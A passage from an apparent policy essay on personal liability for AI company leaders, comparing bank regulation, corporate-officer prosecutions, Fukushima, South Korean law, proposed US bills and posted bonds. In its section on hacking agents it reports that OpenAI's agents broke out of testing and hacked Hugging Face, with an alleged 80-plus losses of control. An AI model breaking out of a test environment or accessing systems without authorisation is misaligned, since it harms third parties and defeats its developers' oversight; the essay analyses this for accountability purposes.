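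Critics can reasonably ask whether it is fair to blame one person when hundreds contribute to a frontier model. TSB's move also involved many people. The board and an executive committee oversaw it, and Abarca shared responsibility for the outsourcing rules with another senior manager. The PRA could still hold him responsible for his part because his role was clearly set out in writing. It blamed him only for failing to check SABIS properly, not for every fault in the platform.

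The greater danger is that a company names someone with little power as the responsible manager. If a head of safety can advise against a release but cannot stop it, the company has someone to blame and its leaders can still ignore the advice. The regulator should therefore refuse to approve a manager who lacks the authority to do the job. Giving several named managers a veto over releases would also help.

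### Reasonable steps without a settled standard

Banks have moved to new computer systems many times, so the PRA could draw on common practice when it judged Abarca. But nobody has much experience of making a highly capable AI model safe, and experts disagree about which tests matter.

A regulator could still judge whether a company met ordinary standards of management without settling those disagreements. It could ask whether the company ran the tests it had promised, whether the manager saw the results, and whether anyone repeated the tests after a last-minute change to the model. A manager should also reassess the safeguards after a near miss, much as Abarca should have reassessed SABIS.

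The obvious starting point is the company's safety policy, which California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish and follow. But if managers face penalties for breaching the policy, companies will want to promise less in it. A regulator would need the power to reject weak policies and set its own minimum requirements.

Even then, the regime would mainly punish carelessness. A manager could run every known test, record the objections, and release a model that still has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. As with Addleshaw Goddard's AI tool, the manager could argue that no available precaution would have removed the risk. A legislature or regulator would have to set a limit on acceptable risk to make that release a breach.

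Managers would also try to protect themselves with paperwork. They might commission unnecessary reports or ask every team to sign a statement that its work is safe. TSB's records suggest that this offers limited protection, because the PRA checked the basis for the signed assurances and found that they partly expressed hopes. An AI regulator could discourage useless documents by examining the underlying test data and interviewing the people who ran the tests.

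### The White House accord names companies, not managers

The United States has a voluntary agreement that partly overlaps with such a regime. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company is supposed to have four layers of oversight: controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of directors that receives all their reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

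The companies agreed on dates in December. They are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and to set minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by that date, according to the White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

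Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. He also suggested a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety. The companies had already adopted or promised some of the accord's measures, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

The outside audit is a strength, because a competent auditor might have noticed before TSB's move that its suppliers' assurances were full of caveats. The board committee could also hear bad news that executives would rather not share. But the accord assigns these duties to companies and committees, so no particular person is accountable if an audit never happens. The 2013 parliamentary commission complained about the same kind of collective responsibility in banks.

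It is also unclear who would answer for a company's promises as a whole. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company, although Sam Altman is its chief executive. If OpenAI were regulated like a British bank, its statements of responsibilities would show which of them was in charge of a release. British banks must also name the chairs of their risk and audit committees as senior managers, and a law based on the accord could require AI companies to do the same for the chairs of their safety committees. The accord allows for such a law, but Trump continues to oppose federal AI legislation.

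### Would a fine or a ban matter to a founder?

The formula that the PRA used for Abarca would produce a much larger fine at Anthropic if the regulator counted share awards as income. Dario Amodei's salary is $1.4 million and his 2026 awards are worth up to $360 million, so a 15% fine would be up to about $54 million, or 0.27% of the value of his founder's shares. If the regulator counted only his salary, the fine would be $210,000.

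A ban could cost him more, because about $240 million of those awards were restricted stock units, and he would lose most of that sum if the ban ended his employment before most of the units had vested. Suppose a founder in this position could gain $50 million by skipping three months of tests and had a 50% chance of getting caught. A fine alone has an expected cost of $27 million, which is too little to deter a founder who cares only about money. Adding a ban raises the expected cost to up to $147 million, which is enough to deter him.

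The expected cost is this high because the penalty applies after a breach, even if no catastrophe occurs. However, the ban would deter less as the shares vested, and the company could weaken it by letting a banned founder keep the award.

A regulator might also hesitate to ban someone. Removing a founder could reduce a listed company's value by billions, and the successor might care less about safety. British regulators can instead attach conditions to a manager's approval. For example, a founder could continue to lead research but lose the authority to approve releases.

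Even under a full ban, a founder would keep their shares, votes and friends in the company. The law would need to stop banned people from directing decisions informally, and to punish managers who took their instructions.

### Who would run it, and whom could it reach?

The regulator would need access to unreleased models, the power to demand documents, and engineers who can tell a serious safety test from a superficial one. It would also have to work much faster than the PRA did in Abarca's case. An AI company could release several generations of models in five years, so the regulator should be able to suspend a manager's approval while it investigates.

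A state could act first, since no federal law is in prospect. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, puts an AI office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. That department already vets people who run banks and insurers, and it requires a company's top executive and head of information security to sign an annual statement on whether the company follows the state's cybersecurity rules. The department would still need a new law to approve or ban AI managers, and Congress has tried before to override state AI rules.

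Britain could start with Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but its parent company in California may make some of the important decisions. The financial regime partly addresses this problem because it can require approval for people at a parent company who have significant influence over the British firm. If they refuse to cooperate, the regulator can restrict what the firm does in Britain.

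A country could use the same leverage over foreign AI developers by letting them sell there only if they had approved managers. That might work for companies that want access to a large market, but it would not work for a developer that publishes its models for anyone to download or uses its most dangerous models only inside its own offices abroad. China's leading developers are mostly beyond the reach of American and British regulators, and the United States and China are not close to a joint regime. The two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents, but Trump said a week later that he saw little reason to cooperate further.

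## Can courts hold leaders personally liable after a disaster?

Courts can punish an AI executive even if no regulator ever approved that person. Victims can already sue company leaders, and prosecutors can charge them, so personal liability requires no new agency. But the victims or prosecutors must prove what a particular leader knew or should have known, and usually that the disaster would not have happened if that leader had acted differently.

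### Victims, shareholders and prosecutors

There are three main ways to take an American company leader to court, and they differ in what the accuser must prove and who gets the money.

| | Suit by victims | Suit by shareholders for the company | Prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental state | Usually negligence | Usually bad faith for directors; gross negligence can be enough for officers | Depends on the offence, from intent down to none at all |
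| Causation | The leader's own conduct caused the injury | The leader's conduct caused the company's loss | Needed for manslaughter, but not for many safety offences |
| Standard of proof | More likely than not | More likely than not | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Who gets the money | The victims | The company | The state |

Victims cannot sue an executive merely for being in charge. They must also allege that the executive's own conduct contributed to the harm, as the plaintiff did in *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986). After a burglary, Frances T. put up extra lights outside her home. The directors of her housing association ordered her to disconnect them, and on the night she complied an intruder raped and robbed her. California's supreme court let her sue the directors personally because she alleged that they knew of the danger and had unreasonably stopped her from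 reducing it.

Victims of an AI disaster might have to prove a longer chain of events. If terrorists used a model to make a virus, a court would ask whether they could have done it without the model, and whether the executive could have foreseen the crime. Even a complete victory might pay little. A $15 billion fortune divided among the families of 100,000 dead comes to $150,000 per death.

Shareholders can sue leaders on the company's behalf. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed such a suit against Boeing's directors over two crashes of the 737 Max, which killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and had ignored warnings after the first crash. The directors' insurers paid the entire $237.5 million settlement to Boeing. If a company is bankrupt, a trustee usually takes over such claims, so victims may get a share along with the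 other creditors.

Prosecutors often charge only the company. In 2020, the California utility PG&E pleaded guilty to the involuntary manslaughter of 84 people in a wildfire that its equipment started. It paid a fine of about $3.5 million, the maximum, and no executive faced charges.

### Guilty without knowing

American food and drug law is unusually strict with company leaders. Joseph Dotterweich ran a firm in Buffalo that bought drugs from manufacturers and resold them under its own label. A jury convicted him over mislabelled and substandard shipments, although nobody had shown that he knew about them. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction 5–4 in 1943, reasoning that the risk should fall on people who could at least find out about a danger rather than on a public that could not protect itself.

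The court explained the rule more fully in 1975, in the case of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors had found rodents in the company's Baltimore warehouse and written to him. His staff told him that a local vice-president was dealing with it, but the inspectors found more signs of rodents when they returned. Park already had reason to doubt his staff after a similar problem in Philadelphia. A jury convicted him, and his fines came to $250.

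Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors must prove that a violation occurred and that the officer had the authority to prevent or correct it but failed to do so. They don't have to prove that the officer knew about the violation. The main defence is that the officer was powerless to prevent it.

Later penalties have been heavier. In 2007 three executives of the company behind the painkiller OxyContin pleaded guilty under the doctrine and paid $34.5 million between them. Jack and Peter DeCoster, who ran an egg company, each received three months in prison after a salmonella outbreak in 2010 that may have made 56,000 people ill. An appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016, but one of the two judges in the majority agreed only because the DeCosters had been negligent. Courts may therefore refuse to imprison an officer who was not negligent.

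The doctrine applies only where a law already makes the underlying violation a crime, and no federal law bans the release of an unsafe AI model. Congress would have to write one, but it could add personal liability in a few words. The Clean Water Act lists "any responsible corporate officer" among the persons prosecutors can charge. California could add similar language to SB 53, its frontier AI law, which now lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own safety policy.

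An AI version of the doctrine would make cases much easier to prove, because prosecutors would not need to show that the officer knew of the violation or that it caused a catastrophe. The main objection is that this would be unfair, because standards for AI safety are far less settled than those for keeping rodents out of a warehouse. The doctrine would therefore suit specific duties, such as keeping test environments off the internet, better than a general duty to build safe AI.

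### The 13-trillion-yen judgment

The largest personal award in these cases followed the Fukushima nuclear accident. In July 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives of the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) to pay the company about ¥13.3 trillion, then worth $97 billion. That was roughly what the accident had cost TEPCO in compensation, decontamination and decommissioning. The four could never have paid that much, and even four of Anthropic's founders, with about $20 billion each, could not have paid it in full.

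The case centred on a government panel's 2002 warning that a huge earthquake could cause a tsunami anywhere along that stretch of coast. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers used the panel's work to calculate that a wave could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, where the main buildings stood 10 metres above the sea. Sakae Muto, one of the executives, asked an engineering society to study the method further, and TEPCO built no new defences in the meantime. The tsunami flooded the plant in March 2011.

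The Tokyo District Court found in 2022 that the 2002 assessment was reliable enough to act on, and that watertight doors and walls would probably have prevented the disaster. The Tokyo High Court cancelled the whole award in June 2025, ruling that the assessment was not strong enough evidence to oblige the executives to shut the plant down while they built defences. The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

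The criminal case ended the same way. Prosecutors twice declined to bring charges, but a panel of citizens forced three of the executives to stand trial for negligence causing death and injury. A court acquitted all three in 2019, and the Supreme Court made the last two acquittals final in March 2025, after the third defendant had died. More than 14 years after the accident, no former executive had paid damages or gone to prison.

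AI leaders will seldom get a warning as precise as TEPCO's 15.7-metre tsunami estimate. The High Court's reasoning also suggests that a warning has to be stronger when the precaution is more expensive. Halting a large training run is expensive, so an executive who carried on after an ambiguous test result would have a similar defence.

Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened, might make judges and juries too harsh after a disaster. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, volunteers considered whether a city should pay someone to watch a drawbridge through the winter in case of a flood. Of those who judged the decision in advance, 24% thought it should, while 57% of those who learned that a flood had followed thought the city had been negligent not to.

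TEPCO's executives escaped liability despite this bias, but other leaders may not. A law could reduce the bias by requiring a company to record its risk estimate and its reasons before each release, and requiring courts to judge the decision on that record.

### South Korea can jail the boss

South Korea has gone further than most countries in threatening executives with prison. Its Serious Accidents Punishment Act took effect in January 2022. If a worker dies because the person running the business failed to set up a proper safety system, that person faces at least a year in prison, a fine of up to 1 billion won (about $700,000), or both. The company can be fined up to 5 billion won. Victims can also claim up to five times their losses if the failure was deliberate or grossly negligent.

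Prosecutors must prove that the executive broke one of the Act's duties and that the breach led to the death. The duties concern management more than the accident, and include providing a safety budget, looking for hazards, and making sure the company doesn't repeat an earlier failure.

South Korean courts have convicted most defendants under the Act but imprisoned few of them. In August 2025, the research service of South Korea's parliament found that courts had suspended about 86% of prison sentences and that nearly three-quarters of cases were still under investigation. Leaving out one very large fine, companies were fined an average of about 73 million won, or $50,000. The main exception came a month later, when a trial court sentenced the head of the battery maker Aricell to 15 years in prison over a factory fire that had killed 23 people, the longest sentence under the Act at the time.

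The Act did not cover workplaces with fewer than 50 workers until January 2024, which allows a rough comparison. These are the labour ministry's counts of deaths in accidents that it investigated for possible safety breaches:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or more workers | 248 | 256 | 244 | 250 |
| Fewer than 50 workers | 435 | 388 | 354 | 339 |

Between 2021 and 2023, deaths fell by 2% in workplaces the Act covered and by 19% in those it did not. A slump in construction probably explains some of the fall at small sites, so the comparison doesn't prove the Act failed. But it doesn't suggest the Act worked, and the parliamentary review found no clear effect on deaths.

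This is discouraging for AI, because prosecutors and executives in South Korea can learn from hundreds of fatal accidents a year. However, the Act has mostly tested the threat of a suspended sentence several years after the accident, so it provides little evidence of how executives would behave if they expected to go to prison.

### AI agents that hack

American lawyers have had a real AI case to argue about since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. At a Senate hearing, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm argued that if the published accounts said "OpenAI employee" instead of "AI agent", they would read like an indictment with a confession in it.

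Current hacking law fits the OpenAI case badly. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains that prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack anyone. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson he would not consider a charge under current law. Another lawyer, Elimu Kajunju, thought only the first company to have such an incident could plausibly claim it did not know its agents might do this. But a company could know that agents sometimes break out without knowing that they will break out of a particular test.

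Ohm's comparison also supports holding the company liable more than it supports holding its leaders liable. If human employees had attacked Hugging Face, prosecutors could have charged them and probably OpenAI too, but not Sam Altman, the chief executive, unless he had taken part. Ohm wants Congress to make developers strictly liable, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Strict liability would again put the cost on the company first.

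In October, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed changing the hacking law to make the operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking in both criminal and civil courts (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Under their AI Agent Accountability Act, an operator would be liable if it knew that an agent would recklessly cause hacking damage, and a developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*).

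The bill's main advantage is that prosecutors would not have to prove that a human wanted the break-in. State attorneys general could also bring cases, so federal inaction would not block enforcement. Every frontier developer knows that its agents can hack, because developers test them for it, so most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. That standard is close to ordinary negligence, which is a low bar for a crime, and hindsight could easily sway the verdict.

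It is less clear whether the bill would reach individual leaders. Murphy said executives should face punishment and might even go to jail, but the reported standards refer only to operators and developers. A chief executive would be at risk if a court counted them as an operator or developer, or if they had personally helped commit the offence. The bill could settle the question by borrowing the Clean Water Act's phrase.

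California has sued OpenAI over the same attack but so far has not named any executive. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the case on 16 November 2026, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names OpenAI's foundation, its operating company and "Does 1-100", which are placeholders for defendants the state may identify later and could include executives.

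Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If he proves this, the same evidence could help a later case against whoever decided to continue testing. But Bonta can win against the company without showing who made that decision.

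### Leaders who knew and went ahead

Giorgos Tsetis, who co-founded a company that sells hair-growth supplements, wants AI leaders to be personally liable. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (2026), he recalls that the threat of legal responsibility for his products kept him awake at night, and argues that it made him a better manager because he worried about dangers that were not on any checklist and made sure bad news reached him early. He was presumably describing the law under which Park was convicted, which also covers supplements.

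His proposal is milder than that law. He would punish leaders only when they release systems they know pose serious risks, ignore their safety teams or deprive them of resources, or hide problems from regulators and the public. He leaves open whether the penalty should be civil or criminal. Tsetis invests in Anthropic and xAI, so he could lose money if their leaders became too cautious, although he expects accountability to build trust in the industry.

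Requiring knowledge makes the rule fairer and reduces hindsight bias, because a court can look at what the leader had read before the release. Hiding a problem is also fairly easy to define. It is harder to judge whether a leader released a model knowing that it posed a serious risk, because leaders who have publicly warned of catastrophe arguably do so with every release. A law could avoid this by requiring proof that the leader knew of a specific fault.

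The economist Dean Baker prefers to use existing laws. In *Like drunk drivers, AI CEOs should be criminally liable* (Baker, 2026), he compares AI chief executives to drunk drivers, who choose to do something that greatly raises the chance of an accident. He doubts that the Trump administration would regulate or prosecute AI companies honestly, and looks to state prosecutors instead. He focuses on disasters he thinks are far more likely than extinction, such as an AI system hacking a city's traffic lights and causing fatal crashes.

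The comparison is useful because drunk driving is a crime even when the driver gets home safely. Some states already punish other kinds of dangerous behaviour even when no one is hurt. New York, for example, makes it a crime to recklessly create a substantial risk of serious injury. A prosecutor could in theory charge an executive who knowingly removed an important safeguard, without waiting for a disaster.

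But AI law has no equivalent of the legal blood alcohol limit that police can test drivers against. A defence lawyer would call experts to testify that the safeguard made little difference. A jury might also doubt that a 0.1% chance of catastrophe was "substantial", even if the expected number of deaths was very high.

### Sending the bill to investors

Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, would let victims recover money from the owners of a company that cannot pay. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (Strine, 2025), he proposes strict liability at first for companies whose AI harms people. If a company uses a shell or an offshore subsidiary, courts would follow the chain of ownership up to a well-funded entity with human investors and managers. If even that entity could not cover the harm, its individual investors would pay.

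He points out that limited liability is a human invention. He argues that shareholders in industries such as tobacco and asbestos have often kept profits from companies that never fully compensated the people they harmed. His proposal would remove the benefit of putting a dangerous project in a company with few assets. It would also spare victims having to prove which executive was at fault.

Strine is mainly worried about shell companies and tax havens, but his principle would also apply to the largest developers. In the earlier example of a $1 trillion company that causes $5 trillion of damage, the company would leave $4 trillion of the damage unpaid. If investors had to cover that sum in proportion to their shares, a founder with 1.5% would owe $60 billion and could not pay in full, while a pensioner with $10,000 of stock would owe $40,000 despite having had no say in the release.

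Billing people like the pensioner helped end double liability for bank shareholders, so a legislature would probably need to exempt small, passive investors while still covering executives who had sold their shares.

### Prison for building superintelligence

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would punish people before any disaster happens. It would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. Anyone who tried to break or evade the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company that did so would face the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

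This approach avoids most of the problems in the TEPCO case. Prosecutors would not have to wait for a disaster, show that it was foreseeable, or prove that one executive caused it. If a superintelligent system could overpower humanity, criminal law could help only by punishing the attempt.

However, the definition is too loose for a crime with a 20-year sentence. It covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's best models arguably qualify. "Persons" could also include junior engineers, not just the chief executive. The sponsors had not released the full text when they announced the bill in September, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), and a later version could define both terms more narrowly.

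Other bills in Congress focus on companies. Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced a product liability bill, the AI LEAD Act, in 2025. It would also cover businesses that deploy someone else's AI if they substantially modified or deliberately misused it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* summary. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Hawley's GUARD Act has advanced further than most, and a Senate committee passed it unanimously in April. It would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots sexually exploit children or encourage them to harm themselves, according to the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

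| Bill | Type of liability | Whom it targets |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Civil and criminal | Developers and operators; its reach over executives is unclear |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Criminal | Individuals and companies |
| AI LEAD Act | Civil | Developers and some deployers |
| CLAIM Act | Civil | Developers |
| GUARD Act | Criminal | Companies |

### What prison adds to a fine

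Prison matters here because some AI leaders are too rich for ordinary fines to affect them. A founder with $20 billion would barely notice a $10 million fine, but would lose a year of life to a one-year sentence like anyone else, even after selling the shares or pledging most of them to charity. The company can pay for lawyers, but neither it nor an insurer can serve the sentence in the founder's place.

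The case of Don Blankenship shows that prosecutors can send a wealthy executive to prison without proving that he caused a disaster. Blankenship ran Massey Energy, a coal company that paid him nearly $18 million in 2009. The following year, an explosion in one of its mines killed 29 men. A jury convicted him of conspiring to break mine safety rules, but prosecutors did not charge him with causing the explosion. He received a year in prison and a $250,000 fine, about 1.4% of his 2009 pay.

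Making it a crime to skip required tests, whether or not a catastrophe follows, would also produce a much stronger deterrent in AI. Suppose a founder worth $20 billion could gain $50 million by skipping three months of tests, which would add 0.1 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe. If the founder can be imprisoned only after a catastrophe, and the chance of conviction is then 50%, the sentence deters only if the founder would pay $100 billion to avoid it, five times the founder's fortune. If skipping the tests is itself a crime with a 50% chance of conviction, the figure falls to $100 million, or 0.5% of the fortune. Many people that rich would probably pay more than that to avoid even a few months in prison.

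Judges might not send convicted leaders to prison. South Korean courts suspended most prison terms even though people had died, and American judges could be even more reluctant to jail a famous founder over a skipped test that hurt nobody. A president could also pardon the founder for a federal crime but not a state one, which gives Baker another reason to prefer state prosecutors. Prison sentences of a few months, for clear breaches that prosecutors can prove quickly, would therefore be a more believable threat than a 20-year maximum that no court ever uses.

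## What would a posted bond add?

A court can make a leader pay only after the harm has happened, and by then the leader may have spent or lost the money. A posted bond avoids this because someone else holds the money, as with a tenant's deposit, from before the risky activity starts until a set period has passed.

### From honest officials to careful polluters

In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), Becker and Stigler proposed bonds as a remedy for corruption. A new official would pay an entrance fee about as large as the temptation to take bribes. The state would pay the official the interest each year as extra salary and return the fee as a pension at retirement. An honest official would end up no worse off, while a corrupt one would lose the fee if caught.

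Environmental economists developed a similar idea from the deposit on glass bottles. Perrings (1989), in *Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research in Innovative Activities*, applied it to activities too new to have an accident record. The regulator would set the bond at the expected damage from the familiar parts of a project, plus the worst loss that people find believable from the new parts, where nobody can calculate a probability. It would not discount that worst loss for being unlikely.

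The regulator would then revise the bond as evidence came in. The firm would give up interest on the money, so it would gain by paying for research that persuaded the regulator to lower the bond. At 5% interest, halving a $1 billion bond would save the firm $25 million a year. The regulator could also delay a launch until the research was done by setting the bond so high that the project would lose money before then.

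This is appealing for frontier AI because developers know more about their models than anyone else and have little financial reason to look for problems. But Perrings expected research paid for by the firm to play down the danger, so the regulator would need its own tests. The worst plausible loss from AI is also enormous. A $1 trillion bond would cost $50 billion a year at the same interest rate, which would probably amount to a ban.

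Costanza and Perrings (1990), in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*, added that the firm should get its money back, with part of the interest, only if it could prove that the feared damage had not happened or would not happen. While a mining company can show that a river is clean, an AI developer that has published a model for anyone to download could probably never show that nobody will misuse it.

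*An experimental analysis of the effectiveness of an environmental assurance bonding system* (Cornwell and Costanza, 1994) tested the idea in a computer game. Volunteers ran a company for 60 simulated years, choosing how much to produce and how much to spend on reducing waste. Between years 20 and 40, the game switched from charging for damage afterwards to requiring a bond for the worst case. In the preliminary results, players earned more profit per unit of waste under the bond. But the company's money was imaginary, and players always played under the bond last, so they may have improved with practice.

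### What a $1 billion bond costs

Suppose a founder has to post a $1 billion bond. The account holding it pays 4% interest, and the founder could expect to earn 9% elsewhere. The net cost of capital is 5%, or $50 million a year. The founder bears this cost however carefully the company operates, so it affects whether people start or stay in the business but gives them no reason to run it safely.

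A bond deters a risky choice only to the extent that the choice raises the chance of losing the bond. If a risky release raises that chance by 0.5 percentage points, a $1 billion bond adds an average cost of $5 million for the founder. A founder who stood to gain $50 million from the release would still go ahead. Deterring that founder would take a $10 billion bond, about half of what each of Anthropic's founders owns, and holding it would cost $500 million a year.

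Changing what triggers forfeiture can do more than enlarging the bond. The table compares a careful founder with a careless one, using made-up probabilities and a $1 billion bond. The yearly cost is the $50 million of lost income plus the expected forfeiture.

| Trigger | Chance of forfeiture, careful founder | Chance of forfeiture, careless founder | Yearly cost, careful founder | Yearly cost, careless founder |
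|---|---|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe | 0.1% | 0.6% | $51 million | $56 million |
| A serious breach of safety rules | 1% | 20% | $60 million | $250 million |

If founders forfeit the bond only after a catastrophe, a careless founder pays just 10% more than a careful one, and the bond is mostly a tax on leading an AI company. Rich founders could afford that tax more easily than new competitors, even careful ones.

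There is some evidence from Texas that keeping firms out of an industry can still reduce harm. In the early 2000s the state tightened its rules so that oil and gas operators had to secure their clean-up costs in advance. The economist Judson Boomhower found that small operators then did less environmental damage and produced less, and that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. This benefit may not carry over to AI, because it is far from clear that the largest developers are also the safest.

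### Separating a disaster from a bankruptcy

Under share-based pay, an employee loses the same amount in a catastrophe as in an ordinary bankruptcy. A bond can also fix this weakness. The imaginary engineer from earlier has $40 million in unsold shares and $4 million in the bank. Suppose a law makes the engineer sell $10 million of the shares and post the proceeds as a bond. These figures leave out tax and interest.

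| Outcome | Engineer's total without a bond | Engineer's total with a bond |
|---|---|---|
| Success: the share price triples | $124 million | $104 million |
| Commercial failure | $4 million | $14 million |
| Catastrophe that bankrupts the company | $4 million | $4 million |

The engineer loses the same $10 million in a catastrophe with or without the bond, because the shares would have become worthless anyway. With the bond, however, the engineer keeps $10 million if the company fails without hurting anyone. That gives the engineer a reason to support a safety measure that might ruin the company over a release that might cause a disaster. If the engineer instead posted $3 million of the cash, a catastrophe would leave the engineer with only $1 million.

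### Company money or personal money?

Most bonding rules apply to companies, which can raise large sums more easily than individuals. But a company's bond has little effect on its leaders. Each of Anthropic's founders owns about 1.8% of the company, so if it forfeited a $1 billion bond, each would bear about $18 million of the loss. A choice that added 0.5 percentage points to the chance of forfeiture would cost a founder about $90,000 on average, compared with $5 million under a personal bond of the same size. If the disaster bankrupted the company, the founder's shares would be worthless with or without the bond, though victims would have $1 billion that other creditors could not claim.

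A personal bond has more effect per dollar, but the person who posts it can escape the loss in several ways:

- **Borrowing.** An ordinary loan leaves the founder in debt after the bond is gone, so the penalty survives. But if the lender can claim only the founder's shares in the company, and those shares collapse, the lender takes the loss.
- **Hedging.** The founder of a listed company could buy put options, which pay out when the share price falls. A large enough position would replace the forfeited money after a disaster.
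- **Reimbursement.** The company could promise to repay the founder, or simply award a generous bonus the following year.

A law could ban such arrangements and make contracts for them unenforceable. Similarly, British banks must make staff promise not to hedge their deferred pay. Informal promises of a bonus would be harder to detect. They would matter most after smaller failures, since a bankrupt company could not pay the bonus.

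The company could pay the founder $50 million a year to replace the income lost on the bond without weakening the founder's reason to be careful, because the founder would still lose the full $1 billion if the bond were forfeited. This would remove much of the burden on leaders who are not already rich, and it resembles the extra salary that Becker and Stigler wanted to pay officials.

### Who holds the money, and who can take it?

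In simple economic models, employers should use bonds all the time. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) shows that an employer who catches only one shirker in 100 could still deter shirking with a bond worth 100 times what the worker gains from it, and would hardly need to supervise anyone. In practice, employers seldom ask for bonds and spend a lot on supervision. In the 1980s, Bank of America had 20 people watching the 3,500 employees of its credit card division.

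Workers' lack of cash does not fully explain why employers rarely require bonds, because employers could still ask for whatever their workers could afford. Courts also refuse to enforce contract penalties that exceed the actual loss, and an employer holding a bond has a reason to accuse the worker falsely. But Dickens and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle is fairness. Managers are reluctant to impose a huge penalty for a small offence, and honest workers resent being distrusted.

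*Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991) applies this research to polluters and identifies three main limits: moral hazard, shortage of cash and legal restrictions. Cash is less of a problem for the richest AI leaders. A statute could override the courts' rule on contract penalties, although an American court might still reject a very large forfeiture as an excessive fine.

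The danger of false accusation is harder to remove, and a neutral holder only partly solves it. Dickens and colleagues illustrate the problem by asking whether readers would trust them with $10,000 that they could only give to charity. Anyone who can trigger the forfeiture can use the threat of it to demand favours. A regulator with that power over a founder's $1 billion could pressure the company on matters unrelated to safety.

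Dividing the work among separate institutions would reduce this risk. A trustee bank could hold the money in government bonds, while the regulator investigated and a court or independent panel decided whether the written conditions for forfeiture had been met. Forfeited money should go to victims instead of the regulator's budget. Sending it to charity would be a weak penalty for Anthropic's founders, who already plan to give away most of their stock.

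The panel would also need a deadline and a rule about who must prove what. It seems reasonable to make leaders prove that they ran the required tests, since they control the records. Making them prove that their model caused no harm anywhere would be much harsher, and experts may disagree about what caused an incident.

### Mines whose bonds were too small

American mining companies have posted bonds for decades to guarantee that they will clean up their sites, but a bond can fall far short of the cost. The owner of the Summitville gold mine in Colorado went bankrupt in 1992, leaving cyanide and acidic, metal-laden water to contaminate the Alamosa River. The state held a bond of less than $5 million, and the clean-up has cost well over $150 million. The bond was meant to pay for ordinary work such as reshaping and replanting the land, not years of water treatment.

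AI regulators could easily make the same mistake. They would probably base the bond on accidents they could describe and whose costs they could estimate, perhaps using the company's own figures. A $1 billion bond would cover all the damage from an accident that just reached the damage threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk, but only 0.1% of the damage from a $1 trillion disaster.

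Some states also let large coal companies "self-bond", meaning they promise to pay for the clean-up without setting any money aside. When Alpha Natural Resources went bankrupt in 2015, it had $411 million of these promises in Wyoming. The state agreed to a deal that gave it priority over other creditors for only $61 million. A bond in an AI company's own shares would have the same defect, because the shares would lose their value when someone needed to collect the bond.

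Even so, inadequate bonds can be better than none. The economist James Boyd reviewed American rules that require polluters to show they can pay for future damage. He found legal and economic flaws but concluded that the rules significantly improve deterrence and the recovery of clean-up costs.

### Bonds for bankers and politicians

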